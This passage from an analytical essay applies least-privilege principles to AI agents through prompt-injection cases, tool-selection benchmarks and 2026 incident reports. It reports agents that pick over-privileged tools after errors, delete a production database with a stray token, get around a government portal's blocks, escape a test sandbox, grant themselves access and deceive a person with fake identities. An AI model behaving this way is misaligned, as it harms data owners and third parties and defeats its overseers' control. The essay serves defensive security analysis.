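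They call the overall difference modest, but on two-tool tasks SEAgent lost about a third of the correct calls. Blocked calls may not be the main cause. In this test, SEAgent also used a memory component that selects which earlier text the agent sees, and this component may have left out something the agent needed. In a version without it, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 79.27 to 71.34 percent, although SEAgent did not mistake any of those tasks for an attack. Across all tasks in that version, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia.

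These figures measure correct calls, not completed tasks, and come from different tasks than the attack results. They don't show how much useful work an agent on AgentDojo would lose if it were completely protected from the attacks there.

The invoice agent would probably lose much more than the API-Bank average. If the company labelled the mailbox as an untrusted outside source and payments as highly sensitive, SEAgent would block every payment that followed from an email. Starting a new round of work wouldn't help, because when SEAgent brings back earlier text, it also restores that text's links in the graph. Memory that outlasts a session raises the same problem over longer periods. The company could label suppliers' emails as trusted, which would remove the protection, or have the bookkeeper approve each payment.

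A better option might be a fixed program that extracts the amount and the order number from the email, rejects anything that isn't a number, and passes only those two values to the part of the agent that pays. A number can't contain an instruction, and the ledger check would catch a wrong amount. The program would be one of the trusted exceptions that Biba's rules need in practice.

### What the three views predict about reading

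People who hold the first view expect fixed checks on an agent's actions to limit the harm, whatever it has read. EchoLeak partly supports them, because the data would have stayed inside the company if the display had been blocked from loading anything from outside. But that check would have had to apply when an answer was displayed, a step that an inventory of tool calls could easily omit. GitLost is harder to reconcile with this view. Posting a comment was a permitted action, and a check without information about where the text came from couldn't have reliably distinguished a harmless comment from a leak.

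The second view, that permissions should belong to the task, explains GitLost best. If the workflow could have read only the repository that contained the issue, it would have had no private file to post. The view helps less with EchoLeak, where the employee's own question could require confidential documents, but task-based permissions would still have put less data at risk.

The benchmark results support the third view's claim that an agent's authority depends on what it has read. Planted text led the unprotected agent on AgentDojo to carry out attackers' goals without any change in its permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues classified eleven attacks on real agents and found that most involved a failure of information flow and only a minority involved a failure of least privilege.

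The evidence on reading favours the third view's account of the problem. Read access is a lesser privilege only if the agent can't act on what it reads and its output can't reach outsiders. But the most promising remedies follow the first view, because software outside the model enforces them. These remedies need records of where information came from and where it may go, which ordinary file permissions don't contain.

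A fairer test would give one agent the same tasks under each of three defences: limits on outputs, read access set for each task, and information-flow tracking. Some tasks would require the agent to act on text written by strangers. The attackers would know which defence they faced, and the researchers would count successful attacks and completed tasks. If limits on outputs stopped as many attacks as tracking did, and the agent completed at least as many tasks, then the first view, that a company can largely ignore what its agents read, would be right.

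## Which tools an agent can call, and with what arguments

An agent calls tools to act on what it has read. In a file system, the nearest equivalent to permission to call a tool is the execute bit, which lets a user run a program file. The three views disagree about how similar these two permissions are. In this section, "privilege" means permission, so a higher-privilege tool is one with broader permissions.

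### Tools compared with system calls

Pirch and colleagues treat an agent's tools as the counterpart of system calls. On Linux, a program saves data with the system call `write`, whose arguments are a number identifying an open file, the memory address of the data, and the number of bytes to write. The kernel's developers define what the call does, and the program's author decides where to use it.

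Many agents instead get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard under which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The invoice agent's `send_email` tool might take a recipient, a subject and a message. The schema can define the types of these arguments as strictly as `write` defines its own, but if it only requires the recipient to be an email address, it allows a stranger's address as well as Keller's.

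| | System call | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | The kernel's developers | Anyone who runs a tool server |
| What the caller relies on | A fixed specification | A description in ordinary language, and a schema |
| When the set changes | Normally with a new kernel | Possibly while the agent runs |
| Who selects the call | The programmer, in advance | The model, at each step |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), servers that support changing tool lists should notify agents that subscribe to updates. Since a revision in July 2026, the lists no longer vary from one connection to another, though they can still change over time (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). An agent can start using a new tool as soon as the tool's description enters its context, whereas an ordinary program can load a new function while it runs but calls it only where some code refers to it.

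A tool's description helps determine what the agent does, and outsiders often write it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, describes this as a supply-chain problem and notes that a malicious description can lead an agent to act unsafely.

Servers can give tools labels such as read-only or destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these labels hints and tell developers to trust them only if they come from a trusted server, because an untrusted server could label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, but some agent software doesn't follow that rule strictly. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

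### When the argument matters more than the tool

The invoice agent uses `send_email` to confirm a payment to Keller. It could use the same tool to send Keller's bank details to a stranger. Permission to call `send_email` covers both calls, which differ only in their arguments.

The execute bit doesn't restrict arguments either. Anyone who can run `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, can give it the name of any file. This is tolerable because the kernel also checks whether the user may delete that file. A tool that opens files can rely on the same kind of check. The mail server has no permissions for individual recipients, so the company has to add its own rules, like those for Keller's invoice.

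An agent with permission to call a tool can pass it any arguments the tool's schema allows, unless another check refuses the call. With a narrow tool such as `get_order`, which takes an order number and returns one row of the ledger, the worst choice of arguments reveals the wrong order.

Permission to call `run_shell`, a general shell tool, is close to permission to do everything the agent's account can do, because the tool takes a command as its argument and a command can be an entire program. If the invoice agent had this tool, it could copy the whole ledger and upload it to a website. It still couldn't change the ledger, because the database would reject the write. But if the harness kept its bank token in a file the agent's account could read, a command could use the token to contact the bank directly, bypassing any check inside the payment tool.

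Checking arguments works much less well for a shell than for a tool that takes an order number. A rule can compare an order number with a list, but there are countless ways to write a command that uploads a file. The company would do better to limit the account the shell runs under or put the shell in a sandbox.

Surapani and colleagues note that the model generates a tool's arguments while it works. An administrator who approves the tool beforehand therefore can't inspect those arguments and can only set limits on them.

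### A census of public tools

How much this matters depends on the kinds of tools agents use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public tools from November 2024 to February 2026, collected from 19,388 Model Context Protocol servers listed on GitHub and the tool registry Smithery. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model's grouping 81 percent of the time.

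Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the sixteen months. They make up only 36 percent of published tools, so the trend has more to do with which tools people install than with which tools exist.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, although they account for about 14 percent of published tools. Servers with action tools made up 94 percent of general-purpose server downloads. Developers are therefore installing more of the tools whose names are least informative about what an agent will do with them. Stein makes a similar point about regulation, noting that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, but a browser tool can download either a necessary file or malware.

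The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

The download figures only roughly indicate how often tools are used. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, count installations instead of calls, and treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. They also leave out companies' private tools. Human experts agreed with the model's division into general-purpose and narrow tools only 72 percent of the time. The census is therefore good evidence of what developers install, but not of how many permissions a typical agent has or how it uses them.

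### Choosing more privilege than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

They call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level is sufficient for the task and the agent has not yet ruled it out. In their tests, any lower-privilege tool that the agent hasn't tried counts as not ruled out.

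In one scenario, a user asks an agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records, and either of two tools could complete the task. One makes the change through the normal personnel system, which notifies the people concerned and keeps a log. The other writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

The benchmark has 544 such scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare and government. In each one:

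1. The agent receives a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher privilege. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each lower-privilege tool was sufficient on its own.
2. The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors that have nothing to do with permissions, such as a failed connection.
3. The agent has up to five turns. It can retry a tool, try another or stop.
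4. The researchers record whether it uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three of the others.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the rates vary so much between models, the figure of six in eleven does not reliably predict how newer models will behave.

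Most models were more likely to switch to a higher-privilege tool after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Models chose tools that used administrator rights or bypassed a safeguard more often than tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

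Yang and colleagues also tried three remedies. Safety training that taught models to refuse harmful requests had little or no benefit. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 21.6 to 85.8 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. A written instruction to prefer minimal permissions helped, though less after repeated errors. Training on examples of low-privilege choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27 percent with little loss of general ability.

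The tools were simulated, and the user never said that a powerful tool was off limits. A person might also try another route after an error. But many of the agents didn't use the less privileged alternatives they had yet to try.

### Labelling each tool's privilege

Agents might choose better if they knew how much privilege each tool had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added an unenforced label to each tool's description, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10. For example, the normal tool for changing an employee's manager had the label "write, cost 3/10", and the direct database tool had "administer, cost 8/10".

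The researchers compared the labels with a written instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools, with both together, and with an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed, but a second call to the same tool always worked. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, in percent of scenarios:

| What the agent received | Higher-privilege tool before trying all three others | Higher-privilege tool at any point | Completed without one |
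|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Privilege labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |
| Response times | 42.5 | 78.7 | 19.5 |

By Yang and colleagues' measure, in the first column of results, the labels halved the problem, but the next column shows that they mostly delayed it. When asked to publish an article, the model without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

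Labels reduced early use of higher-privilege tools by every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely used them early anyway. That model usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only about 20 percent of tasks. Labels and the instruction together raised the share of tasks completed without a higher-privilege tool on seven of the eight models, but on five models that share stayed below a third in every condition.

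Adding an irrelevant label, response times, raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early escalation from 18.6 to 30.7 percent, which shows how sensitive the choice of tool is to the description. In a smaller test on two models, labels still helped when 30 percent of the costs were random. The method therefore tolerates some mistakes, but this also means that a model can follow a false label. The labels in the main experiment separated the two kinds of tools perfectly, which a company's own labels might not do. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

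### Why unused permissions matter more for agents

A conventional program makes only the calls its author wrote. If the invoice program had permission to write directly to the supplier database but no code to do it, the permission would normally go unused. An agent chooses at each step among all the tools in its context, so it can use any permission those tools have.

Supporters of the first view can object that an attacker who takes control of a program also gains its unused permissions, and there may be many of them. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions.

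An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a program before misusing its privileges, but in both studies of tool choice, the agents used unnecessary privilege with no attacker present. Two Qwen3 models used a higher-privilege tool in 8 and 6 percent of the scenarios when nothing failed, and in 70 and 88 percent when the first calls to the ordinary tools failed.

The harness could retry a failed call before the model sees the error, as Li and colleagues suggest for standard errors. In this benchmark, where a second call always worked, automatic retries would probably have prevented most of the escalation by those two models. They wouldn't help when a tool is really broken, and the agent would then choose again from all the tools it has.

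### How far the execute bit is a good comparison

On the first view, a tool permission can work like an execute bit if software outside the model also checks the arguments. Such checks are realistic for narrow tools, which make up most of Stein's census. For a shell or a browser, the useful limits are those on the account and the sandbox, and the tool permission does little to restrict what the agent may do within them.

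The studies of tool choice fit the second view better. Every tool in the benchmark was available to the agent, so a fixed list of permitted tools would have allowed every over-privileged choice. Labels and instructions did not prevent all of these choices, but removing the higher-privilege tools for each task would have. A policy system such as Progent could do this. Choosing which tools to remove is easier in the benchmark than in a company, because the researchers had already established that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient, and a company often can't be sure of that beforehand.

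The third view predicts that agents with the same tools will differ in what they bring about, and they did. Without labels or an instruction, early escalation ranged from 1.5 to 63.4 percent across the eight models. But the most the agents could have done was the same, and limiting their tools would have reduced it for all of them.

The evidence on tool choice favours the second view, mainly because task-specific tool lists remove a choice that models often make badly. However, neither study compared these lists with a well-designed standing list. Researchers could do so in a sandbox with working tools, making some failures temporary and others permanent so that agents sometimes need a higher-privilege tool. One group of agents would keep a standing set of tools with fixed checks on arguments, and the other would receive tools and argument limits for each task. If the first group completed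 as many tasks as the second with no more unnecessary use of privilege, companies could manage tool permissions much as they manage permission to run programs.

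## Which systems an agent can reach

What a tool can do depends on the systems it can connect to. A shell tool is much less dangerous on a machine with no network connection than on one that can contact the company's bank. Companies usually limit connections with a firewall, but people disagree about whether the firewall's rules also show which systems an agent's actions can affect.

In this section, "privilege" means authority. An agent's reach is the part of its authority that covers the machines, accounts and services it can read from or change, directly or indirectly. A firewall rule records only permission to open a connection.

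### What one firewall rule leaves open

The invoice agent's original permissions let it open web connections to any address. Suppose the company now allows web traffic only to three approved hosts: the bank, the mail service, and a tool server that looks up exchange rates. The agent can no longer put data in a request to a stranger's website, but the rule leaves other routes open:

- **Other accounts at the same hosts.** If an old email contains the bookkeeper's own bank login, the agent could use it without breaking the rule.
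- **Services that pass things on.** The agent connects only to the mail service, but the mail service delivers to anyone.
- **Tool servers.** The exchange-rate server can contact any system its operator allows. If the operator adds a tool for fetching web pages, the agent has the whole web again, and the company's firewall rules haven't changed.
- **People.** The purchasing clerk can change a file or open a link on a computer that the agent can't connect to.
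- **The agent's own machine.** Reading a local file doesn't open a connection.

A company can narrow the first of these gaps with a proxy that decrypts web traffic and inspects each request. The proxy could allow payments and refuse logins that use any account but the agent's. Someone would have to write such rules for every service, though, and the rules wouldn't control what the mail service or the tool server did afterwards.

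Services don't always stop an agent from doing harm. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. A firewall rule that let the agent use the booking service would also have allowed the removal.

An agent that reaches systems through people may deceive them. The news agency AAP reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities with a real person. The institute did not say which agent.

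### Nine resources and what a firewall can check

In their review of agent security, Chen and colleagues list nine kinds of resource that an agent may affect through its tools. The list is a useful inventory because it doesn't start from the network:

| Resource | Example | What a firewall can check |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading another program's settings | Nothing, if the file is on the same machine |
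| Shell and processes | Starting a program | Nothing, until the program opens a connection |
| Network | Connecting to the bank | The address, port and protocol |
| Browser | Acting on a site where the user is logged in | The site's address, but not the account or the click |
| Credentials | Finding a saved token | Nothing when the agent reads it, and only a connection when the agent uses it |
| Cloud services | Deleting a rented database | The provider's address, but not the operation |
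| Code repositories and release systems | Changing code that other machines will run | The repository host's address, but not the change |
| Memory stores | Saving a note for a later session | Nothing if the store is local, otherwise its address |
| Physical devices | Unlocking a door | The controller's address, if it is on the network |

A firewall fully covers only the network row, and there it checks only the connection. Chen and colleagues add that a single workflow can involve several of these resources. A coding agent may write a file, run a command and change a repository, which triggers a release to a cloud service. The firewall might register only one connection, to the repository's host.

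Other controls can cover the remaining rows, but researchers have concentrated on controlling tool calls. Of the twelve defence systems that Chen and colleagues compared, eleven do this, while only two contain the agent at all as it runs.

### Inside a machine, inside an organization and beyond it

On one machine, the kernel and any sandbox limit what an agent can reach. Inside an organization, firewalls between parts of the network and the accounts on each server set these limits. The same people can usually inspect and change both the firewalls and the accounts.

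A company's firewall can let an agent connect to another organization's website, but only that organization can give the agent permission to open the files there. Which files the agent can actually open also depends on how well the other organization protects them, and the company can't look this up in its own records.

Credentials can extend an agent's reach from one of these areas to the next. Suppose the invoice agent is trying to solve a problem with a payment:

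1. Its mail token opens the invoice mailbox.
2. An old message there contains the password to the company's shared drive, which the mail provider also hosts.
3. A document on the drive contains an administrator's login for the company's bank account.

Although it connected only to approved hosts, an agent with permission to make payments of up to 5,000 euros gained the ability to raise its own limit.

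To find out in advance which systems an agent can reach, the company would have to list everything the agent can open, search all of it for credentials, add whatever those credentials open, and repeat until a search found nothing new. The list would also go out of date whenever someone emailed a password.

Supporters of the first view reply that when an agent reaches something it shouldn't, someone has failed to apply a known method of isolation, such as disconnecting a machine or restricting a credential. Three cases from 2026 test this claim.

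### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes.

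PocketOS relied on the separation between staging and production, but the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task, according to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026). The token was meant for adding and removing web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but it was valid for any operation. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane (lifeof_jer) says that the agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it. He adds that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken.

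Railway later said it had recovered the data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Railway's founder said the deletion had gone through an outdated interface, which the company had since patched.

The first view's reply largely holds here. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, and so would keeping production credentials out of files that a staging agent could read. Both are ordinary applications of least privilege. A firewall would have helped much less, because changing a domain and deleting a database are both requests to Railway.

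The token was dangerous before any agent used it, but as with other unused permissions, an agent is more likely than a conventional script to find and use it. To isolate an agent, a company therefore has to know about every credential the agent can read, including those no program is supposed to use.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

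The boundary in this case was the portal's own access control. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything.

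Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's earlier contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site and two others "entirely normal", but according to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute.

The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of past runs and sent its email on 10 September, almost three months after the breach. The responsible minister then asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer, better-protected platform. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review and plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task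 force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

Supporters of the first view can point out that the portal was a legacy system. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns agencies that advanced AI increases the risks from such systems and from known vulnerabilities. It also tells agencies to fix neglected basics and says they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A better-protected portal might well have kept the agent out.

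But Services Australia controlled that remedy, not OpenAI. The public statistics and the internal files were on the same server, so a firewall at OpenAI that allowed connections to the portal couldn't have separated them. Blocking the portal would have prevented both the breach and the legitimate research. OpenAI could have given the agent stored copies of public pages instead of live connections, but then the agent couldn't have retrieved figures that weren't in the copies.

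### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test machines had internet access, although Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed the machines were offline and the models' prompt described them as offline.

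Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model entered real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software online, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its systems. The model had no information about this company when it published the software. In the last run, an internal research model got into one company's internet-facing application.

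Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It said it would monitor test transcripts more closely and check its vendors more rigorously. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

This case supports the first view most strongly. If the machines had really been offline, none of the three organizations would have been affected, whatever the models did. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The statement in the prompt probably made the incidents worse, because it led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

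The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 decided despite them that it was still in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, but they show that agents with the same kind of open connection can go further or stop sooner depending on what they infer about the systems they find.

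### When isolation is in place but fails

Anthropic began its review because of an incident that is harder to explain under the first view. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later said its agent had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

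Isolation was in place here, and it failed. Supporters of the first view can answer that human attackers also find unknown vulnerabilities, which is why security engineers use several layers of protection. That is a good reason to add layers, but it also means that a sandbox's rules don't fully describe what an agent can reach if it can find flaws in the sandbox.

The third view therefore describes reach better than a list of allowed connections does. PocketOS lost its database because of a token in a file, and the Medicare breach depended on a weakness in another organization's server. Neither the token nor the weakness would have appeared in the agent operator's firewall rules. The first view's methods are still the most useful for preventing harm, since disconnected machines and narrower credentials would have prevented two of the three cases. Under the second view, PocketOS could also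 give the agent a credential that works only for the staging task.

Researchers could test the views by comparing how well each predicts which systems an agent can reach. They would build a sealed copy of a company's network, with decoy credentials in old files, services that forward requests, and actors playing the staff. One team would list the systems the agent could reach, using only the firewall rules and account permissions. A second team would make its own list by also tracing stored credentials, forwarding services and the staff's likely responses. Agents would then work through ordinary tasks, some with obstacles like the credential error at PocketOS. If the agents almost never reached a system missing from the first list, companies could rely on their existing network and account records. If they often reached systems that only the second list had predicted, companies would need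 to trace these other routes too before connecting an agent to anything important.

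## Whose permissions an agent uses, and for how long

In this section, "privilege" means permission. An agent must present a credential to get into any system, and the credential determines whose permissions apply. On Linux, the kernel determines this for a program by recording which user owns the process. An agent's tool calls go to many systems, and each call may carry the login of the person who set the task, an account that several programs share, or an identity that belongs only to the agent. The three views differ on whether process ownership, session length and resource ownership limit an agent as they limit a program.

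### A login, a shared account or the agent's own identity

Suppose an auditor asks who paid Keller Paper 1,840 euros six months ago. The answer depends on how the company set up the invoice agent:

| | Bookkeeper's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the bookkeeper can open, including files unrelated to invoices | Everything that any program using the account needs | Only what the company has given this agent |
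| Audit | The log shows the bookkeeper, whether the person or the agent acted | The log shows the account, but not which program used it or who asked | The log shows the agent, and shows who asked only if it has a field for that |
| Blame | The bookkeeper, who may have known nothing about the payment | Nobody in particular | The agent's owner in the company, and the person who asked if the log shows one |

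Microsoft warns that teams often don't decide whose permissions an agent uses, so after an incident they may have a full record of tool calls and still not know who authorized them. Microsoft recommends that each log entry include the agent, its role, the user it acted for, and a code linking the entry to earlier steps.

A shared account is the most convenient arrangement and also the most dangerous. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Such a call succeeds if the agent is using an administrator's account, and it looks legitimate in the log. The application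 can refuse the call if the agent has its own identity, because it can then recognize the caller. This is a single anecdote, but the PocketOS agent also took a shortcut when it ran into an obstacle.

An agent with its own identity can still make a call that nobody wanted. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which also depends on what a person delegated. They think every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

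### The intersection rule

A stricter rule takes all the parties into account. Let U be the set of operations the user may perform, A the set the agent may perform, and T the set the task allows. The effective permission is then

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

so a call goes through only if it belongs to all three sets. Suppose the bookkeeper may make payments of up to 2,000 euros and asks the agent to pay and record two invoices that arrived today, Keller's for 1,840 euros and another supplier's for 3,200.

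| Request | Bookkeeper | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Keller 1,840 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Pay the other supplier 3,200 euros | No: above 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Record a payment in the ledger | Yes | No: read only | Yes | Refuse |
| Pay an older invoice for 900 euros | Yes | Yes | No: not one of today's | Refuse |

If the bank checked only the agent's own limit, the second payment would go through. The bookkeeper could then use the agent to make payments the company doesn't allow the bookkeeper to make, and the agent would be a confused deputy for its user.

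The rule fits Surapani and colleagues' account of delegation, in which authority only narrows as it passes from one party to the next. They note that a user may ask for something the company prohibits, and that a company may give an agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. Neither the user's permissions nor the company's are therefore enough on their own to determine what the agent may do.

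Unix's set-user-ID bit replaces the permissions of the person who starts a program with those of the file's owner, whereas an intersection can only remove permissions. If the finance director owned the agent's program file and the bit was on, the process would run with the director's permissions. A director who may pay any invoice and write to the ledger could do everything in the table, so the agent could too.

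That is also the intersection rule's main drawback, because people sometimes need a program to do something they can't do themselves, as with Cisco's laptop order or a password change. One solution is to give the extra permission to a separate program that makes its own decision. In Vuppala's design, the agent can only file a request, and a provisioning service outside its control grants the access. The service reads the approved account and access level from the workflow's records, never from the agent. Like a traditional set-user-ID program, the service has fixed code and one narrow job.

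### What the tokens record

To apply the rule, the bank needs to know about the bookkeeper and the task as well as the agent. Two extensions of OAuth can carry this information.

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) can put both the bookkeeper's and the agent's identities in one token. The harness sends an authorization server one token for the bookkeeper and another for the agent, and the server returns a new token with the bookkeeper as its subject and the agent as its actor. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the bookkeeper, so the bank can't distinguish the agent from the bookkeeper.

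Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace a broad scope, such as "payments", with a structured description of what the token is for. A token for Keller's invoice that used both standards might contain the following, in simplified form:

```
subject: bookkeeper
actor: invoice_agent
authorization_details:
  type: supplier_payment
  action: pay
  amount: 1840.00 EUR
  recipient: account on file for Keller Paper
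expires: in 5 minutes
```

The organization has to decide what a user may delegate, and the receiving system has to enforce that decision. According to Biometric Update, neither standard sets these limits. If nobody has configured the authorization server with the bookkeeper's 2,000 euro limit, it may issue a token for 3,200 euros in the same format as one within the limit.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the token can list the earlier actors in the chain, but under RFC 8693 the receiving service must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. If the invoice agent handed a payment to a sub-agent with a higher limit, the bank would ignore the invoice agent's limit, so the authorization server would have to apply it before issuing the token.

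Describing a payment also doesn't stop an agent from making it twice. Suppose the bank pays Keller but the connection fails before the agent receives the confirmation, so the agent tries again. In Vuppala's design, the receiving system accepts each confirmed request once and answers an identical retry with the original tracking number. A bank that did this wouldn't pay Keller a second time.

A token also doesn't prove that a person approved anything. If the agent can click its own approval button, the record of approval isn't evidence that a person gave it. For risky requests, Vuppala would require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check.

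The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidance on agent identity. Its proposed design tenets, according to Biometric Update, call for one component to choose the agent's actions and another to check whether the agent may take them. Anderson's reference monitor uses the same separation. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems with companies, has also proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Both proposals leave each organization to decide what its staff may delegate.

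### What outlives a session

The harness replaces the invoice agent's expired mail and bank tokens every morning, so their expiry hardly limits the agent. Other things survive the end of a session altogether:

| What remains | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | A note from Monday that Keller wants its confirmations sent to a new address | Deleting the note, or discarding notes that came from outside text |
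| Scheduled task | A daily run that a bookkeeper set up before leaving the company | An end date, and a check that the person still has the job |
| Sub-agent | A helper that is still checking orders with its own token | Revoking the helper's token together with its parent's |
| Standing token | A key from a trial project that never expires | Revoking the key at the service that accepts it |

Most of this is familiar from ordinary computing. Unix has long run scheduled jobs under a user's account after the user logs out, and old keys are a common problem. A memory file is different because it affects how the agent uses its permissions the next day but isn't itself a permission. A conventional program's saved settings can also affect how it uses its permissions, but only within the limits of its code.

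Standing tokens often begin as a reasonable shortcut. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* describes a team that tests an agent with an existing account or key. The trial becomes part of daily operations, the original token stays active, and the agent gets broader permissions as it takes on new tasks. An agent may also inherit its creator's permissions and keep them after that person changes jobs. The intersection rule prevents this only if the service looks up the user's current permissions at each call. Vuppala's provisioning service similarly checks, after an approval, that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has the authority to do so.

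The same article, by an executive at the identity-software company JumpCloud, cites the company's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US. Non-human identities outnumbered employees in 83 percent of their organizations, but only 21 percent had controls to govern them. A quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40 percent six months earlier. JumpCloud has a commercial interest in the results, and "non-human identities" normally includes ordinary service accounts as well as agents. The survey suggests that many companies have lost track of their accounts, but it doesn't measure how much harm agents have done with them.

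Restricting what a token permits can limit damage more than making it expire sooner, which is a common recommendation. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and few tokens expire that quickly. Suppose a manipulated invoice agent, without the daily cap, paid 4,900 euros every two seconds. It could make 14,400 payments with an eight-hour token, and still make 450, worth about 2.2 million euros, with a fifteen-minute one. With a token that permits one payment to Keller, it could make only that payment, whether the token lasted five minutes or a day.

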